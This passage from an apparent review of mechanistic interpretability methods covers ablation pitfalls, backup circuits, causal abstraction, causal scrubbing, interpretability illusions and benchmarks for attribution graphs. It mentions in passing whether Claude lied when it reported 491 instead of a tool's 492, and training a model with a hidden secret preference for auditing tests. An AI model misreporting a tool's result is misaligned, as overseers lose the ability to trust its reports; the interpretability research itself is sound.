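This is known as feature splitting. A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. For example, a feature for US cities can end up excluding New York and Los Angeles. If those cities have their own features, the dictionary may still reconstruct the model's activity well, but the label "US city" would be wrong for the very cities someone might use to test it.

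The narrow features may represent real differences, such as those between contexts where "during" is likely. But if larger transcoders divide the word into more features, at least some of those divisions depend on the transcoder. So if a researcher removes one "during" feature and the model still outputs "during", we learn little about how the model stores the word.

Supernodes get around this problem, but they hide some of the graph's detail. An arrow between two supernodes is a weighted average over the features in the receiving group. Suppose the receiving group has two equally weighted features, and "Texas" features supply 40% of the input to one and nothing to the other. The diagram would show a single arrow of 20%, which describes neither feature.

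Grouping features by hand also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general. One prompt may activate three of a concept's features, and another may activate four different ones. A researcher who labels both groups "say 'during'" has assumed that they do the same job, which is part of what comparing the prompts was meant to test.

Feature labels are unreliable even when the subject is simple. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from text samples alone, before plotting them on all the sums. For example, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature. They expect the problem to be worse for features related to refusal, where no table of all possible inputs exists.

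### When removing one part changes nothing

Suppose a model can get from Dallas to Austin by two paths. Path A goes through Texas, and path B is a memorised link. Each path sends a signal of 1 to component C, which promotes "Austin". The result of an ablation depends on how C combines the signals.

| How C combines the paths | Both paths intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
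| OR-like: A + B, but never above 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND-like: A + B − 1, but never below 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive: A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR-like case, removing either path alone changes nothing. Someone who tested the paths one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model can't answer without at least one of them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the same problem with two neurons whose combined effect levels off, and compares it to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle on its own, so removing one makes no difference, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

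Restoring parts one at a time, by contrast, misses the AND-like case. If a researcher starts with both paths disabled and restores one, C stays at 0 in the AND-like case but rises from 0 to 1 in the OR-like case. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort connections. Those that matter only when removed are AND-like, those that matter only when restored are OR-like, and those that matter in both directions are additive.

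They tried this on GPT-2 small with the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary". Removing one OR-like connection hardly affected the output. Removing two AND-like connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more. The OR-like result is nearly guaranteed, because the method selects connections whose removal seemed not to matter. The comparisons between one and two removals are better evidence for the classification. In their experiments, OR-like connections typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND-like ones joined paths for different functions that were all necessary. If the two searches don't find circuits of similar size, the sorting misclassifies additive connections as one of the other types.

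OR-like combinations also help to explain why searches return different circuits for the same behaviour. If a search tests path A first, the output doesn't change, so the search deletes A and then has to keep path B. Testing B first would keep A instead. Gradient-based methods can miss both paths, because C's output no longer responds to small changes in either one.

Attribution graphs are less vulnerable to this mistake. If two paths each contribute 1 to C's input, both get an arrow of 1, even if either path alone would have been enough for the answer. Finding that the answer survives the ablation of one path therefore doesn't refute that path's arrow. But the arrows alone don't show whether the paths can replace each other.

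Correct arrows can also form a chain with no overall effect. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had not rolled. Similarly, removing a feature leaves the answer's score unchanged if the feature's effects along two real paths cancel out.

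It is unclear how common pure OR-like combinations are. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown several parts of a large language model simultaneously causing an effect that each could have caused alone. Contributions usually add up, so removing one part measurably changes the score even if the answer stays the same. Researchers can therefore avoid some of the problem by recording scores as well as answers.

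### Backups that take over

Evidence for backups is stronger. GPT-2 small answers "Mary" partly through attention heads called name movers, which copy the right name to the output. When Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other heads took over much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer can cause later layers to compensate, a form of self-repair they named the Hydra effect.

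Even a correct graph can mispredict such an ablation, because it leaves out a backup that was inactive on the original prompt.

Self-repair can reverse the apparent importance of two parts. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replaced the values of GPT-2's name movers with values from a contrasting prompt and measured an effect of 0.14. Doing the same to the backups had an effect of 0.74. The name movers looked less important because the backups compensated for them. When the researchers held selected later parts at their original values so that they could not compensate, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' effect was 0.60.

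For example, suppose the main part contributes 5 to the right answer, and a backup normally contributes 0 but contributes 4 if the main part fails. Removing the main part lowers the total from 5 to 4, an apparent effect of 1. If the backup is held at 0, removing the main part lowers the total from 5 to 0, an effect of 5. Both numbers are correct, but the 5 measures what the main part contributed to this answer, while the 1 measures what the model would lose without it.

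GPT-2's backups don't fit this example perfectly. If they had been idle while the name movers worked, replacing their values should have had little effect, unless the new values interfered with the answer.

Researchers rarely know in advance which parts to keep unchanged, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many choices of which parts to replace and which to keep. It would be impossible to try every combination in a large model, so their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of parts are worth testing. It starts with large sets, where joint effects show up, and moves on to smaller ones to separate the individual parts.

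They tested it on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks for each model. One of their measures, "net", is the damage that removing a circuit does to its own task minus the average damage to other tasks, which comes close to a definition of specialisation. Some circuits from an older gradient-based method did badly on this measure because they were necessary for a behaviour but not specialised for it. In Qwen3, removing these circuits damaged their own task about as much as removing the best circuits did in four cases out of five, but in three cases it did more damage to other tasks on average.

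JuntaLearner's advantage over simpler methods was modest. With one fixed setting per model, its average net score was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for patching one head at a time. Choosing the best setting for each task raised its score to 0.54, but this favours JuntaLearner. Freezing later heads lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and improved the net score only on Qwen3. Testing sets of heads was more consistently useful, and on Llama the method took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for testing every head. So interactions matter for understanding particular heads, but ignoring them doesn't always produce a much worse circuit.

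### How much of a group matters

Interpretability researchers often change a whole group of parts and report that the answer changed. In a 2026 demonstration, the interpretability company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* in Qwen3-32B. Removing them changed the answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", but removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, few enough that all 4,096 subsets can be tested. The neurons came from the models' own MLP layers, so the results don't directly test transcoder features.

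In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital city from two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal mattered most. Setting them all to zero cut the margin between the scores of the right and wrong options by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The combined effect of the selected neurons was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects, and removing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on new questions.

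There was no sign that these neurons carried information about Paris or any other city, although by the usual standards they look like a circuit for recalling capitals. When Yavuz replaced their values with their values from other capital questions, the margin didn't change. The neurons had nearly the same activity on every question, with a typical value of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. They affected the model's performance because they supplied a roughly constant signal that it needed in order to answer well.

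Revealing this required a content-matched control, in which the replacement values come from a similar prompt with different content, rather than a control with random neurons. Many experiments on attribution graphs suppress features or set them to negative values, so they could lead to the same mistake. Swapping in features from a matching prompt, as in the experiment that changed Austin to Sacramento, is more informative.

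The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they have when the model answers the first step alone. In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate step above the final answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did.

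The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Simple addition explains many of these alternatives, even though they may look like backups. Suppose each of four neurons can lower the margin by 1.2. If the margin is 2, any two of them are enough to change the answer, so the four form two interchangeable pairs. If the margin is 4.5, all four are necessary. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate alternatives existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz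 chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the exact contrast is tentative.

These groups were more specialised than the group for capitals. Changing them on a different question, with values from that question's own first step, typically lowered the margin by 9–18%, compared with more than 150% on their own question. But using values from an unrelated two-step question also typically lowered the margin by 85–92%, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". The experiments changed only the last token position and compared each group with a single random group.

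### Circuits that only look specialised

Finding different circuits for different inputs may suggest that a model has a specialised circuit for each. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by varying how common the words in a task were. They used ACDC, so their results concern component circuits rather than attribution graphs.

The task was to copy a sequence. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the same five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers drew words from four frequency bands, and from a mixture of all four as a control. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

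The circuits did look specialised. Two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found in only one condition helped that condition in particular. They started with a core of connections found in all five conditions, added the connections unique to one, and measured the gain in accuracy on each condition. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the condition the added connections came from and 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the source condition, so connections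 that seemed to be for rare words, for example, were almost as useful for common ones.

The researchers call this phantom specialisation. Only about 1% of the connections unique to one condition reappeared in all three samples, which suggests that ACDC was selecting among several workable routes. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in models above 70 million parameters. Those found in all five recovered only 14% in the largest model, so requiring a connection to appear in every circuit can exclude much of the shared mechanism.

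In another test, which didn't rely on the circuits, the researchers replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on another and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. This worked equally well within and across word-frequency bands. But the models settled on their answers in later layers when the words were rare, so the computation seems to be the same for rare words but to finish later.

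A test that finds no specialisation is convincing only if it can detect specialisation when it exists, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention and the memorised rule on MLP layers. The same procedure now found circuits that overlapped little, and the parts unique to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a clean division in a small model built to have one, but it might still miss a subtler division in an ordinary language model.

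A second task, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, gave similar results. The unique connections were 94–99% as useful on other bands as on their own. One of the five models kept an advantage of about two percentage points on its own band, so the study doesn't rule out slight specialisation.

When researchers test a circuit, they commonly keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Doing so raised the accuracy of the strict core by 22 to 85 percentage points. Much of a circuit's apparent success can therefore come from connections the search never selected.

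Makou and colleagues did not test for specialisation at individual token positions or among features inside a component. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all positions together, and one attention head or MLP layer can carry many features. Attribution graphs separate both positions and features. A graph could therefore reveal real specialisation for rare and common words that this study missed, or it could show different features that are as interchangeable as the connections were. To find out which, researchers would need to move features from one condition's graphs to the other's and check whether the original model still copies the right word.

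## What it means for two systems to share a mechanism

If researchers moved features from the graphs for rare words into the graphs for common words, and the original model still copied the right word, we would naturally say that both sets of graphs describe one mechanism. Similarly, the mechanism claim about attribution graphs is that the original model passes through the same intermediate steps as the graph. But no part of a language model is labelled "Texas", so we need a rule for when an event in the model counts as the same step as one in the graph.

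### Causal abstraction

The most developed rule comes from the theory of causal abstraction, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set it out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It relates a network to a simpler algorithm that people can understand. Researchers write a mapping that assigns each of the algorithm's variables to its own part of the network and translates the activity there into a value of the variable. They ignore any parts left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this equation holds for every intervention that the mapping can translate:

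translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

So we should get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm.

The standard check is an interchange intervention, which is patching combined with a hypothesis about what the patched value means. Researchers run the network on a source input and copy the activity of one part into a run on a base input. They make the same swap with the matching variable in the algorithm, then compare the network's output with the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

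An algorithm can leave out steps and still be a correct abstraction. A sorting program may make thousands of comparisons, but a description that gives only the state of the list after each pass is still correct. Similarly, a graph of the XOR-AND network that connects the inputs directly to the answer may be an acceptable summary, and is wrong only if we read it as a complete list of steps.

### Testing the order of an addition

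*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the hypothesized algorithm, replacing x + y with its value from the source gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activity at L from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12.

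A network that first forms y + z at L would also answer 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Each number is 3 higher in the source than in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the total. A source of (4, 7, 9) distinguishes between the possibilities.

| What L contributes to the answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 |
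| x + z | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| y + z | 1 + 7 + 9 = 17 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 |

The first row covers a location where x + y is present but unread, like the "Austin" direction.

An answer of 14 counts against the other orders, but it doesn't quite establish that the network has added x and y by layer L. The same answer would appear if L held the two numbers separately and a later layer added them. To rule this out, researchers also need to look for a part of L that lets them swap x without y, and fail to find one.

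Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran tests of both kinds on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers (x, y and z) from 1 to 10 without error. They found the locations with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a set of directions in a model's activity until swapping along them gives the algorithm's answers. Up to layer 4 they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11 they could swap only the total. Between those layers, no partial sum fit perfectly, but x + y fit better than x + z or y + z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so z can't affect what it computes at y.

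The hypothesis that some part of the model carries x + y + z was perfectly accurate at every layer. But this result is uninformative because the hypothesis could not easily have failed. Swapping everything the model has retained about the three numbers is bound to produce the source's answer.

Partial accuracy is harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. Their solution is to allow for the model using different algorithms for different inputs. On a logic task with 64 inputs, single algorithms were perfectly accurate on at most about half of them, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. They used the results of the same swaps to choose which inputs to assign to each algorithm, so selection may account for some of the improvement.

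### Reading an attribution graph as an algorithm

In these terms, an attribution graph's nodes are the variables and the transcoder supplies the mapping. The experiment that changed Austin to Sacramento came close to an interchange intervention, because the new features came from a run on another prompt and the graph predicted a specific new answer. Setting a feature to a negative value is different, because the mapping doesn't specify a corresponding change in the algorithm.

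Causal abstraction also concerns an algorithm that runs on many inputs, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. To apply the standard, researchers must first generalise "Dallas, Texas, Austin" to a procedure such as "find the city's state, then find the state's capital". They could then test that procedure on hundreds of pairs of cities. A failure might mean that the graph was wrong about Dallas, or only that the model handles other cities differently.

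### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable has the right effect, while causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether the network needs anything the hypothesis leaves out. Researchers replace the activity of each part named in the hypothesis with that part's activity on another input for which the hypothesis predicts the same value. For everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, they use activity from randomly chosen inputs. They make these replacements backwards through the whole network, so a single scrubbed run can combine activity from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

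For the adding network and the input (1, 2, 3), researchers could take L from a run on (2, 1, 8), where x + y is also 3. They could take the part that carries z from a run on (7, 5, 3), and the rest from runs on any inputs. The network should still output 6.

This test is hard for an attribution graph to pass. Pruned features, error nodes and attention patterns all affect the output, so a hypothesis that leaves them out passes only if the model behaves the same way when all of them are scrambled at once. A graph that omits how the model recognised the right option in a multiple-choice question would probably, and rightly, fail.

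But scrubbing may be too strict a test for a rough outline, which is what most published diagrams offer. Suppose the adding network does form x + y first, but ten small parts that the hypothesis omits each shift the total by up to 0.2. On ordinary inputs these shifts cancel out. When the ten parts take their values from ten unrelated inputs, the shifts could add up to 2, and the network might answer 8 instead of 6. A nearly correct hypothesis would then score much like a false one. Scrubbing may also put the network into a state that no real input produces. Yet it would still pass a network that holds x and y separately at L, because replacing (1, 2) with (2, 1) leaves the total unchanged.

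### When the mapping does the work

Both tests depend on the mapping, and a sufficiently powerful mapping can make them meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm can match any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different internal states in the network.

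For example, suppose the adding network keeps x, y and z separate until its last layer, so that x + y never exists inside it. An unrestricted mapping can still identify the internal state for (1, 2, 3), compute 1 + 2, and assign the variable the value 3. To set the variable to 11, it can insert any internal state that makes the network output 11 + 3 = 14. Every swap succeeds even though the mapping, not the network, computes x + y.

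Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary". They matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They could also match it to trained models too small to do the task. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the mapping carries some information. But nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

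The proof doesn't apply if the mapping has to be linear, and most interpretability methods impose roughly that restriction. Transcoder features are also fairly simple, and they aren't trained to make interventions succeed. A successful swap between "Texas" and "California" is therefore much more surprising than one through an unrestricted mapping.

This protection is incomplete because a dictionary of 30 million features can memorise a great deal, as the lookup table for addition may illustrate, and because researchers add further freedom when they decide which features to group together. The restriction to linear directions is also an assumption about how models store information. If a model stores some of it in another way, the features will miss it. A more flexible mapping would find it but would also make the tests easier to pass.

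### Waking a dormant path

A linear mapping can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input, but nothing downstream depends on it. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0. Swapping either one alone does not change the output.

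Now swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a run on 5 into a run on 1. With v for this direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the input were 5. The swap takes its information from the unread unit and passes it through the dormant one, while the unit that normally determines the output stays at 1. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input along v.

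Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the signal the model uses to represent which of the two names came first, and measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, no preference remains.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All hidden activity of the layer 8 MLP | −8% |
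| A trained direction in that activity | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Swapping the MLP's entire activity slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction within it removed nearly half that preference. Removing the part of the direction that no later component reads eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream did better in further checks, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the model uses it. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and not relying on the final output alone.

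Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as real facts about how the network represents information. They mainly argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output would also make the good direction, h₃, fail the test. Part of h₃ lies in a combination of h₂ and h₃ that cancels out in the output. They calculate that swapping only the rest of h₃ from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

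That result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues shorten the direction when they remove its unread part, but they note that the original experiments rescale the remainder to length 1, and they expect this to make matters worse. In this network, rescaling helps, and a swap along the rescaled remainder gives 5, the full effect. But the suspicious direction v has the same rescaled remainder, so it passes the check too. Because the small network has only one output, it can't show whether the check works, so the results from GPT-2 matter more.

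Some of Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Almost any method could find a direction that forces one particular answer. In the experiment with names, the MLP direction changed the model's final choice only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a consistent shift of nearly half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

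The deeper disagreement is about whether to treat the whole MLP layer or the separate signals inside it as the unit. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the swap might have separated them. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible but think it unlikely, because they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Either way, the layer as a whole didn't provide the signal on these prompts, so the swap is poor evidence about how GPT-2 normally gets its answer.

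Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. For small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. If the figures for GPT-2's MLP were additive, swapping the rest of its activity would have an effect of about −55%. A direction can therefore have a large effect because it leaves out activity with the opposite effect, without isolating the concept any better.

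Training pushes DAS toward such directions because its usual objective rewards larger effects. On one benchmark, its typical score was two to three times that of swapping the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

Transcoders have no such incentive, but people can reintroduce it by reporting only the largest effect from many ranges of layers and strengths. Strong interventions also carry a more general risk of activating dormant pathways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions push a model into states it doesn't normally reach. Some of these departures are harmless, while others activate dormant pathways, and the paper offers no general way to tell which is which. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*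 (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason. The interventions in the antonym experiment were strong, but they produced sensible answers in three languages, which makes a lucky side effect unlikely.

### What faithfulness is for

A commenter on the XOR-AND experiment told Lange and colleagues that an unfaithful graph was a concern only insofar as it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested running the transcoders on inputs other than 1 and −1 to see whether they failed. Lange agreed that this would be a useful test but thought faithfulness required more. Two models could use different mechanisms to multiply, one repeated addition and the other the method taught in school, and still give the same correct answer for every pair of numbers.

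Interventions can distinguish the two models, however. To calculate 23 × 4, the first model adds 23 repeatedly, getting 23, 46, 69 and then 92. If we change its running total from 46 to 47, its answer becomes 93. The second model multiplies 3 by 4, writes 2 and carries 1. It has no running total to change, but raising the carried digit from 1 to 2 changes its answer to 102. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines causal structure by what would happen under interventions like these.

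Under that definition, requiring the same steps still means requiring correct predictions, but about a wider range of situations. How wide the range must be depends on the purpose. We can ignore the running total if we only want to forecast a model's answers to new multiplication problems, but not if we want to edit the model or watch for an intermediate step while it works. We also need to know the steps to tell whether Claude made a mistake or lied when it reported 491 instead of the tool's 492, because both produce the same sentence on that prompt but differ in what would have changed it.

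An explanation can also make correct predictions on one prompt while describing the cause at the wrong level of detail. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying the target's crimson color caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, a feature for "Dallas in a question about capitals" could pass every test on the Dallas prompt and still be misleading if the model would have treated any other Texan city the same way.

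Interventions may also leave some differences unresolved, particularly in how arrows connect the nodes. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which swapping activity between inputs singled out one set of nodes as the best circuit, but several ways of connecting those nodes scored the same.

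## Tests that could tell a right graph from a wrong one

Researchers can check a method most directly on a network whose mechanism they already know. They compile a program into its weights, or train it to use a chosen circuit, and then see whether the method finds that mechanism. A method that fails this test is hard to trust on a language model, where the same mistake would go unnoticed.

### Planted circuits and the MIB benchmark

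*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a test of this kind. The researchers trained a model to use a known circuit to choose between "John" and "Mary". They then scored every connection in the model with each method and measured how well the scores separated the circuit's connections from the rest. The measure, AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing.

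The best method, a variant of edge attribution patching, scored 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Patching each connection in turn and measuring its exact effect scored only 0.28, so this method tended to rank the planted connections below the others. On GPT-2 small, however, exact patching was narrowly the best method for finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results. It is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of changing connections one at a time can be a poor guide to what happens when several change together.

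Most of the benchmark has no planted answer. It covers four tasks and four ordinary language models. One of its two tracks scores circuits by their faithfulness, but subtracts the result for an empty model, with every component ablated, from both parts of the ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty model) / (full model − empty model)

If the preference for the right answer is 5 in the full model, 1 in the empty model and 4 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 3/4. The benchmark calculates this for ten circuit sizes and combines the results into two measures. One gives better scores to circuits that perform the task well. The other gives worse scores for any departure from the full model's behaviour, even when the circuit does the task better than the model.

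The second track comes closer to testing the mechanism claim, because it uses interchange interventions to test for particular intermediate values. In the sum 17 + 25, for example, the model may carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If so, replacing that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. For the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, distributed alignment search succeeded on 65% of swaps at its best layer, and sparse autoencoder features succeeded on 55%. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the raw coordinates of the model's activity.

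None of the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared in either track used transcoders, so we can't use these scores to predict how attribution graphs would do. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes later entries to the benchmark, in which nonlinear mappings from activity to variables substantially improved results. Those improvements need careful checking, since a flexible enough mapping can itself compute the variable.

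The closest results for transcoders come from simpler systems, such as the XOR-AND network, where the per-layer transcoder kept both steps and the cross-layer transcoder lost the second. A useful next step would be to draw graphs for the small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained to copy some answers and memorise others. A correct graph should show the memorised answers coming through MLP features and the copied ones coming mostly straight from the prompt.

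Researchers can also train a model of realistic size to have a hidden property, such as a secret preference, and give its graphs to people who don't know what the property is. This would test whether the graphs help people discover something true about the model. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the trainers know what the model does but not how it does it.

Finally, researchers can generate artificial activity from features they choose, then check whether a method recovers them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 known directions as the features, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and nearly all of those were among the most common.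 One of the three used JumpReLU, as the transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* do. Transcoders may do better, as they did in the earlier test on unusually sparse MLPs.

### Untrained networks

A method can also fail by finding a mechanism where there is none. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

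*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Parts of its activity still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it is harder to deal with effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network.

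Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this kind of test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described a sample of the features, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions identified the words on which each feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random models, especially for the larger ones.

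Features in random models mostly responded to one word or a few, while the later layers of trained models had features that responded to a wider range of words. A random network still passes on information about its input, so it might have a feature for "Dallas". The test is more useful for intermediate steps such as "Texas", which the model has to learn.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a milder comparison, in which they left the model unchanged but either froze part of the autoencoder at its random starting values or let its directions move only a little. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. Even a successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder's training has found the model's own features.

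These studies tested dictionaries and other tools rather than attribution graphs. Researchers could test graphs by training transcoders on a randomised model, drawing graphs from it, and mixing them with graphs from the trained model. If people who don't know which is which find equally convincing stories in both, a convincing story is not evidence of a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only one block of the network, or using a partly trained version, which would show more precisely where a finding comes from. The paper says that beating a random network is only a weak test. A method could pass it easily and still choose the wrong one of several plausible mechanisms in a trained model.

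### Editing a fact

Nobody knows a large language model's full mechanism, but researchers can make a known change to the model and see whether the graph changes in the right places. Friedman and Song (2026) did this with Gemma-2-2B in *Circuit-Diff*. They used MEMIT, a method that overwrites a fact by altering the weights of a few MLP layers, to change the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome. They drew attribution graphs before and after the edit with the same cross-layer transcoder.

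Many of the differences made sense. Features active in texts about the Grand Palais and the Louvre disappeared, and features for Rome, Roman mythology and the papacy appeared. Some of the new features were on the last token of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, among the layers MEMIT had altered. But one feature at this position also turned up in 12 of the 25 edits the researchers compared, most of them about unrelated facts. It probably reflects how MEMIT edits the model rather than anything about Rome.

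The edit also made the graphs less complete. In a test of 20 edits, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, and the completeness score fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts.

Part of this drop follows from the design. At the first altered layer, the MLP receives the same input as before, so the unchanged transcoder makes the same estimate. Whatever the edit adds to that layer's output goes into the error node. The graph can show later features responding to the edit, but it has no feature for the edit itself. Friedman and Song fine-tuned the transcoder on the edited model's activity, but this did not restore the replacement score. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) avoids the problem in another setting by keeping the base model's MLPs and using separate features for the difference between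 the base model and its fine-tuned version.

Listing everything that changed was not informative, because new features made up 94.4% of the graph across 500 edits. Friedman and Song therefore kept only features whose activity changed more than nearly all features did on prompts about unedited facts. This reduced the share of new features to 14.0%.

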